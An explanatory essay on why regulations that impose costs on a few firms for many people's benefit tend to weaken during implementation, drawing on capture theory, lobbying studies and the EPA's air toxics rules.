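# Why regulation that protects many people from a few firms can weaken after it passes

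## How a law can impose costs on a few firms for the benefit of many people

Many regulatory laws make a few companies pay for something that benefits a very large number of people. Examples include limits on car exhaust, capital requirements for the biggest banks, and newer laws that put safety duties on the handful of companies training the most powerful AI models. The people who benefit are *diffuse beneficiaries*, who each gain a little and have no standing organisation to defend the rule. The firms that pay are *concentrated targets*, few in number and each with a strong reason to contest the rule.

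A bill becomes law at *enactment*. *Implementation* is everything afterwards that gives the law effect, from writing detailed rules to fining offenders. Scholars of regulation have suspected since at least the 1950s that when a law imposes costs on a few firms to benefit many people, the public tends to win at enactment and the firms tend to win during implementation. Their suspicion rests on a fairly simple argument about who has reason to stay attentive. It has good critics, and some of these laws have remained effective.

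### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few or on many. He argued that each of the four combinations produces its own kind of politics. His scheme appeared in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), his edited collection of case studies of American regulatory programmes (reviewed in DeLong 1982, *Models of Regulation*).

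The clean air example below comes from *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on environmental law by the political scientist Melnick. The other examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | The Sherman Antitrust Act, a general law against monopoly |
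| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Workplace safety rules, with unions on one side and employers on the other |
| A few | Many | Client politics | The Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out and fares high |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | The 1970 Clean Air Act, which made car makers cut exhaust for everyone's benefit |

The last row covers laws that protect many people from a few firms. Its name refers to the *political entrepreneur*, a politician, official or advocate who takes on the work and expense of organising people who would not organise themselves.

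Peter Schuck, as DeLong reports, objected to Wilson's scheme because often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops Wilson's axes altogether, on the ground that politics itself shapes who bears the costs. It sorts issues by whether each side has an effective organisation, and so it places environmental protection under interest group politics, because there are now environmental groups that fight for it. A sensible reading of this disagreement is that a law's place in the table can change as the public behind it becomes organised or loses its organisation.

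### Why a larger stake can lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act on an interest all their members share.

Suppose a rule on factory smoke is worth $20 a year to each of 100 million people and costs each of five firms $200 million a year. The public gains $2 billion a year and the firms lose $1 billion, so the rule's total benefit is twice its total cost. A lobbying campaign that cut the chance of enforcement by ten percentage points would save each firm an expected $20 million a year and cost each citizen an expected $2.

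In total, the citizens stand to lose $200 million from the campaign, while the firms stand to gain $100 million. Even so, any one of the five firms would profit if it paid for a $15 million campaign alone. The 100 million citizens could match that spending with fifteen cents each, but collecting the money would cost at least fifteen cents per person.

A citizen would also lose money by contributing voluntarily. Suppose $2 from everyone would cancel the campaign's effect. Her $2 would buy a hundred-millionth of that result, worth about two millionths of a cent to her. She breathes the cleaner air whether she gives or not. This is the *collective action problem*, in which large groups provide too little of a shared good because each member can "free-ride", or leave the effort to the others. She also has little reason to learn about the rule, since an hour of reading would take time worth more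 to her than the $2 at risk. Economists call this rational ignorance.

Olson's argument relies too heavily on the assumption that people act on narrow self-interest. Melnick reproduces figures showing that the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 some ten years later. People send small sums to causes they believe in, foundations pay for lawyers, and courts award legal fees that finance the next case. Firms also have collective action problems, and trade associations often cannot agree on a position. Olson's argument still holds in that it is easier for the five firms to organize than for the public, because they can act without a movement, a foundation or an inspiring cause.

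### How such laws pass anyway

Rules like the smoke rule do become law, although Olson's logic, taken literally, implies that they never would. Usually something has first drawn the public's attention. A train wreck, a bridge collapse or a mass shooting can make politicians afraid to be on the wrong side of a subject that most voters had ignored. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, organised opponents typically respond by delaying, because attention subsides. Public anger over corporate scandals also has a mixed record of changing policy, especially in the United States, according to the introduction to the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, an interview with Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who study public reactions to such scandals.

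Someone has to turn public attention into votes in Congress. Melnick's example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, who labelled legislators' votes as for or against the consumer. Newspapers and television spread the labels, and challengers used them at the next election. This spared Nader the nearly impossible task of organising consumers, and after he had done it a few times, the threat was enough. Environmental groups copied the method with a "Dirty Dozen" list of legislators. The method depends heavily on publicity. Greg Wetstone of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who used it, told the conference that prompted Melnick's essay, "When the media pays attention, we win." Much of implementation is highly technical, and Wetstone added that his side lost when an issue was highly technical or when officials settled it in a back room.

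Rivalry between politicians can then push a bill well beyond what any lobby asked for. In 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie was the frontrunner for the Democratic presidential nomination and had made air pollution his issue. President Nixon, hoping to act first, proposed binding national air quality standards. Muskie, whom public interest groups were also criticising, responded with a stricter bill, which Nixon signed. It required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars and set a 1975 deadline for meeting the air quality standards.

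Sometimes firms want the rule as well. If a regulation raises a product's price by more than it raises some sellers' costs, those sellers profit. A company that has already bought the required equipment would also rather not compete with one that hasn't. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues) mentions Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. In 1977, producers and miners of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists to get a law requiring power plants to install scrubbers, which protected eastern coal against cleaner coal from the west.

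The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that gain when a town bans Sunday liquor sales. Melnick accepts the phrase but thinks economists have exaggerated the bootleggers' importance. He argues that they are usually the junior partners, who rarely start the campaign and cannot sustain the policy for long once the Baptists lose their political strength. A firm's gain from a rule is therefore poor evidence that the firm brought it about. American makers of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, were late to support the treaty restricting them, and Congress eventually taxed away their windfall from it.

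### Bernstein, Stigler and Peltzman

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which Melnick quotes at length, describes how a regulatory agency changes as it ages. A short burst of public agitation produces the law and an agency with a crusading spirit. The public and politicians then turn to other things. Without their support, the agency falls back on settled procedure, comes to value good relations with the firms it supervises, and eventually surrenders to them.

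In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit from the start, so it need not weaken after it passes to serve them. He acknowledged that some rules, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, are plainly onerous, but called them exceptional. Part of his evidence was a comparison of the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. The pattern fits his theory, although a state that cared only about its road surfaces would also have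 let heavier trucks onto better roads.

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, softened the claim by putting it into algebra. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, imagines an official who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

In Peltzman's model, a larger transfer to the group an official favours makes its members more likely to support the official, but the tax or higher price that pays for it makes everyone else more likely to oppose the official. The official stops increasing the transfer when another dollar would lose as much support as it gained, which happens before the industry gets everything it wants. Where consumers or producers differ among themselves, the official can also gain by splitting the benefits. Peltzman concluded that agencies will not serve one economic interest exclusively.

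Peltzman conceded in ProMarket (2021) that capture theory mainly helps explain what happens after regulation begins. It is much less able to explain why regulation begins at all, because industries so often fight it. They resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once the rules exist, the industry usually plays a prominent part in how the agency uses them.

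Peltzman learned from his own experience that organised interests can also lose. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted to deregulate trucks and railways. Gerald Ford, then Republican minority leader in the House, blocked the idea, explaining that most members had truckers and a local branch of the truckers' union in their districts. By 1975 inflation was high, the largest railway had gone bankrupt at public expense, and Ford was president. He asked for a bill within eighteen months, and within five years, Peltzman recalls in ProMarket, the committee's whole agenda was law.

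Wilson thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term *regulatory capture* for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, then show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended the move, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. An industry's satisfaction with its regulator is weak evidence of capture, because drift, coincidence or error might have produced the same outcome.

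The standard is demanding, and one famous piece of evidence doesn't meet it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would grow friendlier with age. His letter shows only what he expected, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is common.

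### The stages of implementation, and what counts as failure

Implementation has five stages: rule-writing, funding, monitoring, penalties and amendment. In the smoke example, an agency writes rules that turn the statute's general duty to reduce harmful smoke into a limit on a named pollutant by a set date. Its funding determines how many engineers and inspectors it can hire. It monitors what leaves the chimneys with its own instruments or through the firms' reports. A penalty of $1 million a year will not deter a firm that saves $200 million by ignoring the limit. The firms can ask the legislature to amend the law even before the first limit takes effect.

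*Implementation failure* is a lasting gap between what a law requires and what officials apply, without a considered decision that the law was wrong to explain it. Several other situations resemble it. If a statute limits the wrong pollutant and the agency fully enforces that limit, people will keep coughing because the law was badly designed, even though the agency implemented it successfully. If new measurements show that a required filter does nothing, the agency might drop the requirement after publishing the data and hearing objections. That is a justified revision, even if the firms welcome it. An agency with forty inspectors may also send them to the largest plants first, because the law lets it set priorities. But if inspectors haven't visited a single small plant in ten years, while the limit still nominally applies to all of them, priorities no longer explain much of the gap.

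Revisions are hardest to judge when they have a respectable reason and a powerful sponsor. Useful evidence includes whether the stated reason came with data, whether it would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain, and whether the change went further than the reason required. When a law has been amended, the comparison has to be with the law as first enacted, because otherwise a legislature could close any gap between what the law requires and what happens by repealing the duty. A law can also fail without capture. If an agency lost its engineers to a government-wide hiring freeze, the same smoke would stay in the air even if the five firms had no influence over the agency.

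## Why the winning coalition fades after the vote

The coalition that beat the five smoke firms starts to break up on its own, so the firms may not need to do much at first. Voters, legislators, advocates and donors all had reasons to push for the bill, but most of those reasons disappear once it passes, while each firm still faces a cost of $200 million a year.

### Who leaves, and why

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem and then loses interest. A problem may trouble specialists for years before anyone else notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and for a while people believe that a determined effort will solve the problem. They gradually learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, others get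 bored, and by then another problem has usually begun to alarm people. Downs didn't think the effort was all wasted, because agencies and programmes that began during the excitement tend to outlive it. The legal scholar John Coffee has described a similar cycle in financial reform.

The political entrepreneur has more practical reasons to leave. A senator who sponsored the smoke law already has the credit for it. Another year on smoke would mean hearings about monitoring equipment that few voters would follow, while a new crisis would offer her a new bill. An advocacy group has a similar problem, because its donors will more readily pay to pass a law than to dispute a test procedure. Other members of the coalition had their own reasons for joining. A lung charity might go back to its campaign against smoking, and a company that wanted the law to burden its rivals might now ask for an exemption.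 They all agreed that the bill should pass, but they may not agree on the limit for each pollutant.

The decisions also move to places where taking part costs more. Suppose a useful comment on the draft smoke limit takes $300,000 of engineering and legal work. That is 0.15 per cent of what the rule costs one firm each year, but a tenth of the budget of an environmental group with $3 million, which would probably also have to ask the firms for the data. *Politics beyond institutional design* (Cezar 2024), a working paper on trade lobbying, reviews earlier research consistent with this. In that research, citizen groups seem to do best while politicians are still deciding which problems to take up, and organised interests that comment on draft rules often get changes they want.

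### How small losses compound

If each of the five stages of implementation preserved 80 per cent of a law's remaining force, the law would have 80 per cent of its original force after rule-writing, 64 per cent after funding, 51 per cent after monitoring, 41 per cent after penalties and 33 per cent after amendment. A smoke law that promised the public $2 billion a year would deliver about $655 million, even though nobody had repealed any of it and each loss on its own could pass for an ordinary compromise.

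Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Implementation* (first published in 1973). They studied an ambitious federal effort in the late 1960s to reduce persistent unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* reports that implementation problems undercut the effort. The project needed many approvals from a variety of participants, and Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied together the chances of getting each one. On that logic, a project that needs twenty approvals, each 90 per cent likely, has only a 12 per cent chance of getting them all. They blamed "the complexity of joint action", as quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book. This explanation competes with those based on industry influence, because a long enough list of approvals can stop a programme that nobody opposes.

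The calculation also makes it hard to understand why any federal programme succeeds. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, showed that the odds improve markedly when officials can ask again, bundle several approvals together, or use early agreements to help win later ones. If an approval has an 80 per cent chance and officials can try once more at the same odds after a refusal, the chance rises to 96 per cent, and the chance of getting all five such approvals rises from 33 to 82 per cent. But persistence helps whichever side can keep trying. A firm that fails to weaken the draft rule can try again at the budget hearing, with as much at stake as before.

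The five stages of the smoke law aren't independent either. A budget cut can weaken monitoring and penalties at once, and a law with committed defenders at one stage probably has them at the next. Suppose half of all laws keep all their force at each stage and the other half keep 60 per cent. The average at each stage is still 80 per cent, but after five stages half the laws are intact and the rest have 8 per cent of their force, for an average of 54 per cent. Losses can overlap too. If a rule exempts small plants, the law loses nothing more when inspectors skip them. A court can also restore force that the law lost at an agency.

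The 80 per cent figure is invented. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities in Pressman and Wildavsky's model, and the same criticism applies here. The multiplication shows only that modest losses could combine into a large one, and we would need evidence to tell whether a particular law suffered them.

### How much lobbying comes after the vote

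There is better evidence on whether organised interests keep lobbying after a bill passes. Most theories of lobbying assumed they had little reason to, because the vote settled who won. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014), a Harvard dissertation, checked this assumption against 633,731 lobbying reports filed between 1998 and 2012. American law requires lobbyists to report who paid them, how much, in what period, and which bills they lobbied on.

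Hye Young You studied 174 laws that began as House bills between 2001 and 2010 and passed by a type of vote that the House generally uses for important and controversial measures. She matched each law to every lobbying report that mentioned it, which gave 76,641 matches, and compared the quarter each report covered with the date of Congress's final vote. Where the order was clear, 43.6 per cent of the lobbying came after the vote. Many reports covered the same quarter as the vote, so their lobbying could have come before or after it. If all of that lobbying is counted as coming before the vote, the share is still 37.3 per cent. Some lobbyists were working on laws that had passed more than twenty months earlier.

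Average lobbying spending per issue was about the same before the vote ($50,000) as after it ($51,000), when the spending in each report is divided by the number of issues it covered. The overall share of lobbying that came after the vote, 43.6 per cent, depends heavily on a few years, since over half of the matches involve laws from the Congress of 2009 and 2010. *Ex Post Lobbying*, an earlier poster based on 27,537 matches, put the share at 49.6 per cent. The dissertation's abstract describes the share as "almost half", which is a little generous for 43.6 per cent, but the old assumption that lobbying stops at the vote was plainly wrong.

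You's explanation is that many firms lobby late to get something for themselves. Her model gives a firm's gain from a law as:

gain = β·α·Π + (1 − β)·P·Π − lobbying costs

Π is the total value of the law to the industry, and β is the proportion of that value which all firms share without further effort. The firm's part of the shared value depends on its market share, α. The rest goes to whoever lobbies for it after passage, and P is the fraction this firm wins. If β is 1, nobody has a reason to lobby once the bill has passed, and the closer β is to zero, the more value remains to lobby for.

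The model also contains a collective action problem among the firms. In the simplest version, the largest firm pays for the whole campaign to pass the bill, and smaller firms join afterwards to compete for P. The model assumes that the industry wanted the bill, but Hye Young You argued that the later competition would look the same if the industry had opposed it. Her example is CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, two companies that run derivatives exchanges. Both strongly opposed the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, but after it passed they fought each other over its limits on trading positions.

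So a large part of the 43.6 per cent may have nothing to do with weakening a law. A company that lobbies to sell smoke monitors to the government, for example, doesn't weaken the smoke limit. But a private benefit can also harm the public, as when a refinery gets an exemption and its neighbours keep breathing the smoke. You's totals don't separate these cases, and they include universities and hospitals as well as the firms that a law targets. The totals are good evidence that organised groups keep lobbying after the vote, but only weak evidence of what happens to the law.

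Cezar studied the same kind of reports for American trade agreements. For the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, 30 per cent of the lobbying took place after Congress approved it. You's figure is higher, but it covers 174 varied laws rather than one trade agreement, so the two are hard to compare. Cezar also found that groups which had lobbied before approval tended to lobby more often afterwards. Membership organisations, including trade associations and unions, filed roughly a tenth fewer reports after approval than individual companies and other single organisations. He attributes the gap to the difficulty of getting members to agree each time on what to ask for.

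This suggests that business coalitions weaken too, although a firm can carry on without its association. Associations also keep lobbying. Membership bodies spent all ten of the largest annual sums in Cezar's list of lobbying after approval, and the US Chamber of Commerce spent eight of them.

His results on complexity are more tentative. Among the half of organisations that spent most on trade lobbying, spending rose when the implementing law was more complex, which he calls "capture by sophistication". Only well-funded groups can work out what a complicated rule will do and which parts to lobby on. The effect didn't hold for the very biggest spenders, perhaps because they already had all the influence money could buy. If the result is right, it is still a reason to doubt that making a rule longer makes it safer.

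### Waiting for someone to complain

Congress doesn't watch most of what its agencies do. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that this was a sensible choice rather than neglect. Regular inspection, which they compared to a police patrol, uses up legislators' time on agencies that are mostly behaving properly. Under *fire-alarm oversight*, legislators instead let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions through hearings, access to information and the courts, and then wait for complaints. This saves legislators time and earns them the gratitude of the people whose complaints they settle.

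A complaint about an agency also needs a legislator to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008), who studied why individual legislators intervene in agency decisions, point out that procedures written into a law reduce the need for such interventions but don't remove it. If the senator who sponsored the smoke law has moved to another committee, a residents' group may have to complain to someone who has never heard of the problem.

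More often there may be no complaint at all. People will notice soot on their washing, but not that a chimney is releasing 60 units of a colourless gas when the limit is 40. If a child nearby develops asthma, her parents can't tell whether the extra 20 units caused it. The firm knows what each inspection costs it and will complain within the week if the agency is too strict, but when the agency is too lax, the people who should complain don't know they have a reason to.

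A legislator who relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly that the agency was too harsh, even while it was enforcing only half of the limit. For this kind of law, the alarms are biased towards the firms. Congress can correct some of this bias by making firms publish measurements from instruments they don't control, or by giving groups a *private right of action*, which lets them sue over a violation without waiting for the agency. An environmental group with a chemist and a lawyer can then raise the alarm for people who can't smell the gas. This works only as long as someone pays them, so it again depends on donors staying interested.

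### Why some reforms last

Some laws that benefit the general public keep their force, even against organised opposition. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examined why some reforms last and others don't in six areas of American policy, including taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and government purchasing. He concluded that a reform lasts when it changes who has power and what they want. Such a reform creates groups with a stake in the new policy, gets firms to make investments that are hard to reverse, and breaks up the institutions through which its opponents used to work.

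Airline deregulation did all of these things. According to Kelman's summary in *How to sustain reforms*, Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system. Airlines that had depended on it went bankrupt, new ones appeared, and carriers invested in routes that made sense only without the old rules. Anyone who wanted to restore the old system would have had to rebuild an agency and defeat a new industry.

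Most of the other reforms Patashnik studied did worse, often without being repealed. He calls it "smothering" when a reform stays on the books but later policies destroy its purpose. His verdict on the 1990s reforms of government purchasing was mixed. They gained support among career officials and new technology suppliers, but the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a scandal than from letting officials take sensible risks. Kelman, who helped lead those reforms, found hardly anything in the analysis to disagree with.

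A smoke limit has little of the support that saved airline deregulation, because nobody can sell the cleaner air and become rich enough to defend the rule. Whether the limit lasts may depend largely on how firms comply. If a firm has already spent most of the cost on a filter, repeal would save it little. If it complies by burning cleaner, more expensive fuel, repeal is worth as much to it in the tenth year as in the first. The assumption that firms' stake in repeal never changes is therefore much more accurate when they comply by switching fuel than when they install filters.

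In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said legislators should be wary when a law's beneficiaries are diffuse and a particular group faces large short-term losses. This describes the laws in the last row of Wilson's table fairly well. He also thought that polls taken when a law passes predict its future poorly, and that organised supporters matter more. It is especially hard to build a following for public health rules because each person sees so little of the benefit.

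Patashnik cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that a federal programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of being substantially changed or ended in each year of its first decade. Over ten years, that comes to more than a third of programmes. Only about 1 per cent a year are ended outright. Programmes that get through the decade are much more likely to continue unaltered, presumably because they have had time to acquire supporters.

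According to SoRelle's (2025) review of Patashnik's later work, *Countermobilization*, he expects a sustained backlash where a policy's opponents have a motive, the means, and openings in political institutions. The few firms that a regulation targets usually have all three. In the United States, those that lose in Congress can still try the agency, the courts and the states. SoRelle doubts that all such resistance is backlash. Existing theories already predict that those who bear concentrated costs will fight hardest, so she would reserve the term for people who feel that they are losing status. Her objection is reasonable, and Olson's calculation of costs and benefits explains the firms' behaviour better than anger does.

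### Laws that survive for a century

Laws can last even though support for them fades easily. In a Stanford paper that Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) brought to a wider audience, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies on which Americans had voted in close referendums since 1900, and found that they tended to last.

Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so counting the survivors would show little about the effect of passing. Freitas-Groff instead used a regression discontinuity design, comparing policies that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold on either side. A measure that got 50.5 per cent of the vote probably had much the same support as one that got 49.5 per cent, and which of them passed was close to an accident. Any large difference between the two groups decades later should therefore come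 from the outcome of the vote.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in place, against just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades. After that, the gap stopped closing. The pattern was similar across policy topics, and there was evidence of the same effect in smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and foreign referendums.

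Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. He found little sign that voters had changed their minds or that policies had created their own supporters, which fits poorly with Patashnik's theory. His explanation also fits poorly with a simple account of coalition decay, because here the loss of attention protects the law. Repeal requires a sponsor, a campaign and a majority, which an old policy that nobody is thinking about is unlikely to attract. Policies that interested people more were less persistent.

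These results rule out the claim that laws generally disappear from the statute book once the excitement is over. They are much weaker evidence about enforcement, because Freitas-Groff recorded only whether a policy, or some version of it, was in place. A smoke limit with two hundred inspectors and the same limit with two would both count. He also had too few cases in any one field to tell whether pollution rules, for instance, differ from the rest. He found that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which hints that a policy's strength is easier to bargain over than its existence.

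The firms have good reason to prefer a weakened law to a repeal. A vote to abolish the smoke limit would be news and might bring back the people who had fought for it. A cut to the inspection budget would be one line among thousands, which makes it easier to reduce what the law does without drawing their attention.

Some of the weakening happens without lobbying. Suppose the statute sets a maximum fine of $1 million and Congress never amends it. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, the fine loses half its real value in about 23 years, even though the whole law remains in force.

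## US air pollution law: toxic pollutants and acid rain under one statute

The Clean Air Act is the main American law on air pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carries it out. Two of its programmes protect much the same scattered group, the people who live downwind of industrial chimneys. One, under Section 112, covers hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and mercury, which can cause cancer or other serious harm in small amounts. The other, which Congress added in 1990, covers sulphur dioxide from power stations, which causes acid rain.

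Section 112 achieved very little in its first twenty years, while the acid rain programme met its targets early with almost complete compliance. The same agency runs both programmes under the same statute, so the contrast is useful evidence about how a law's design affects its implementation. The comparison is imperfect because sulphur dioxide is much easier to regulate than a long list of industrial poisons.

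### A duty too strict to use

The 1970 act required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and to limit each one at a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Once EPA listed a substance, it had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to make it final. Congress didn't say whether or how EPA should consider cost.

This works for a poison that is harmless below some dose, but many of the substances cause cancer, and scientists couldn't identify a safe dose for them. Read literally, the duty allowed no emissions of them, which would have closed refineries and chemical works. If EPA listed such a substance, it would soon have to choose between shutting down an industry and setting a limit that a court might strike down as too weak. The act set no minimum number of substances to list, so EPA could avoid the choice by studying a substance for longer.

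By 1990 EPA had listed eight substances and set limits for seven of them: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radionuclides (radioactive substances). It set some of these limits only after environmental groups pressed for them. The limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, shows how slow the process could be. In 1976 EPA based it on what the best available equipment could achieve. Environmentalists sued because the limit wasn't zero, and EPA agreed to propose a stricter one but withdrew the proposal in 1985. In 1987, seventeen years after Congress created the duty to set these limits, a federal appeals court ruled that EPA must first decide, without considering cost, what level was safe, but that "safe" didn't have to mean free of risk.

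Setting seven limits in twenty years was a failure to implement the law, but industry influence explains only part of it. Firms disputed the science and had reason to prefer delay. Even without lobbying, however, officials would have hesitated to use a power that seemed to require closing factories, so a less demanding duty would probably have protected more people.

EPA also knew too little about the plants it was regulating. *The Political Economy of Environmental Regulation*, a textbook chapter, describes a joint study by EPA and the oil company Amoco of benzene emissions at a refinery in Virginia. EPA had based its rule for refinery wastewater ponds on research from 1959. The study found that the ponds emitted a twentieth of the amount predicted from that research, and that most of the benzene was escaping from the docks where workers loaded fuel onto barges. Amoco built a $41 million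 system to treat the ponds, while the larger leak, which it could have controlled for $6 million, remained unregulated. To avoid such mistakes, an agency needs data from the industry, which can choose what to provide.

### What Congress changed in 1990

The 1990 amendments took away most of the discretion EPA had used to avoid acting. Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute, so the agency no longer had to justify each listing. For the first round of rules, Congress also replaced the health test with a comparison between plants. Limits for existing plants had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 per cent of plants in the same industry. New plants had to match the best-controlled similar plant.

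This greatly narrowed the technical argument. Nobody initially had to establish how many cancers a given amount of benzene would cause, and firms couldn't easily claim that a limit was impossible when some of their competitors already met it. But within eight years of each technology-based rule, EPA had to check whether the remaining health risk was still too high.

Congress also set a timetable, with the first rules due after two years and the last after ten. If EPA missed a deadline by eighteen months, a default known as the "hammer" applied. Every plant in the overdue category had to apply for a permit, and the permitting authority, usually a state, had to set a limit for that plant equivalent to the one EPA should have written. A company with plants in six states could face six different limits. Delay had not harmed firms under the 1970 act, but the hammer gave them a reason to want the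 national rule finished, even if they disliked its contents.

Melnick traces provisions of this kind to the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s. They had read Bernstein on how agencies decline as they age, and they wrote detailed rules, strict deadlines and citizen suits into environmental laws to protect the new regulators from that decline. Melnick thought they had largely succeeded. Section 112 fits his view poorly before 1990 but better afterwards, when EPA wrote dozens of toxics rules in the time it had previously taken to write seven.

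EPA rarely issued its air toxics rules on time. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, found that EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules they studied, or 73 per cent, under court orders after being sued for missing deadlines. They expected, but had not yet confirmed, that environmental groups had brought nearly all of these suits. Such suits are cheap and usually succeed, because the court has to decide only whether the statute set a date and whether the agency missed it. The deadlines were useful even though EPA kept missing them, because outsiders could easily enforce them.

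Power stations, a major source of mercury and the industry with the most at stake, kept a discretionary step. Congress told EPA to study them before deciding whether to regulate their toxic emissions at all. EPA decided in 2000 that it should, reversed itself in 2005, lost in court in 2008 and issued limits in 2012, more than two decades after the amendments.

### Who took part in writing the rules

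Wagner and colleagues studied 90 rules that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009, which made up nearly all of its limits on toxic emissions from major industrial sources. Law students used the index of each rule's public file to record who had contacted the agency, when and how. They also read EPA's account of the significant comments on each draft and classified the resulting changes as weakening or strengthening the rule.

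| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before EPA published a draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |

Before a draft rule appeared, industry had 120 informal contacts with EPA for every one from a public-interest group. EPA and industry also exchanged an average of 86 communications per rule through formal requests for information. This stage lasted about four years, compared with about eighteen months from the draft to the final rule. Courts encourage agencies to settle most questions early, because an agency that changes a draft substantially may have to repeat the comment process. By the time the public could comment, EPA had usually made many of the important choices.

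Industry commented on every rule, while public-interest groups commented on fewer than half. EPA made about thirteen significant changes to the average draft, and 83 per cent of the changes weakened it. The agency rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one. Drafts that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

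These figures fit the theory of concentrated targets very well, but they don't show how much protection the public lost. The students counted changes but couldn't reliably measure their size, so a small correction to a form and a large exemption could each count as one. They also disagreed fairly often about how to classify a change, and disagreed most on the few changes that favoured public-interest groups. EPA's summaries generally didn't name the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. Some of those requests must have been justified. If Amoco had persuaded EPA to relax its rule on wastewater ponds, this method would have counted the change as a weakening.

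EPA might also have written its drafts too strictly, expecting to retreat. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because a court judges each objection on its merits and wouldn't uphold an excessive limit just because the agency had compromised elsewhere. The statute also restricted how far EPA could retreat by tying limits to the best 12 per cent of plants, though which plants belonged in a category and how to measure their emissions could still be disputed.

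State governments contacted EPA about nine times per rule before the draft, far more often than public-interest groups did. In the sample of rules where students read the states' comments, states that took a clear position more often wanted greater protection, although they frequently disagreed with one another. Some of the diffuse public therefore had state governments, with their engineers and budgets, representing them.

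The imbalance had little to do with which party held the White House. In a preliminary comparison, Wagner and colleagues found few significant differences between the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, and Clinton's EPA was, if anything, more inclined to weaken rules after industry comments. The major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules in nineteen years. Public-interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments per rule on those 12 and 1.4 on the others. Most of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so it may have been a result of the groups' involvement as much as a cause.

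Lawsuits over deadlines may even have made the imbalance worse. When a court orders officials to finish a technical rule by a certain date, the quickest way to do it is to rely on the firms that have the data. Environmental groups got EPA to issue the rules but often left industry and the agency to work out the content.

After the 90 rules became final, EPA changed about 70 per cent of them at least once, and 13 per cent of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption". Courts influenced the final rules less than lawyers tend to assume. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the rules.

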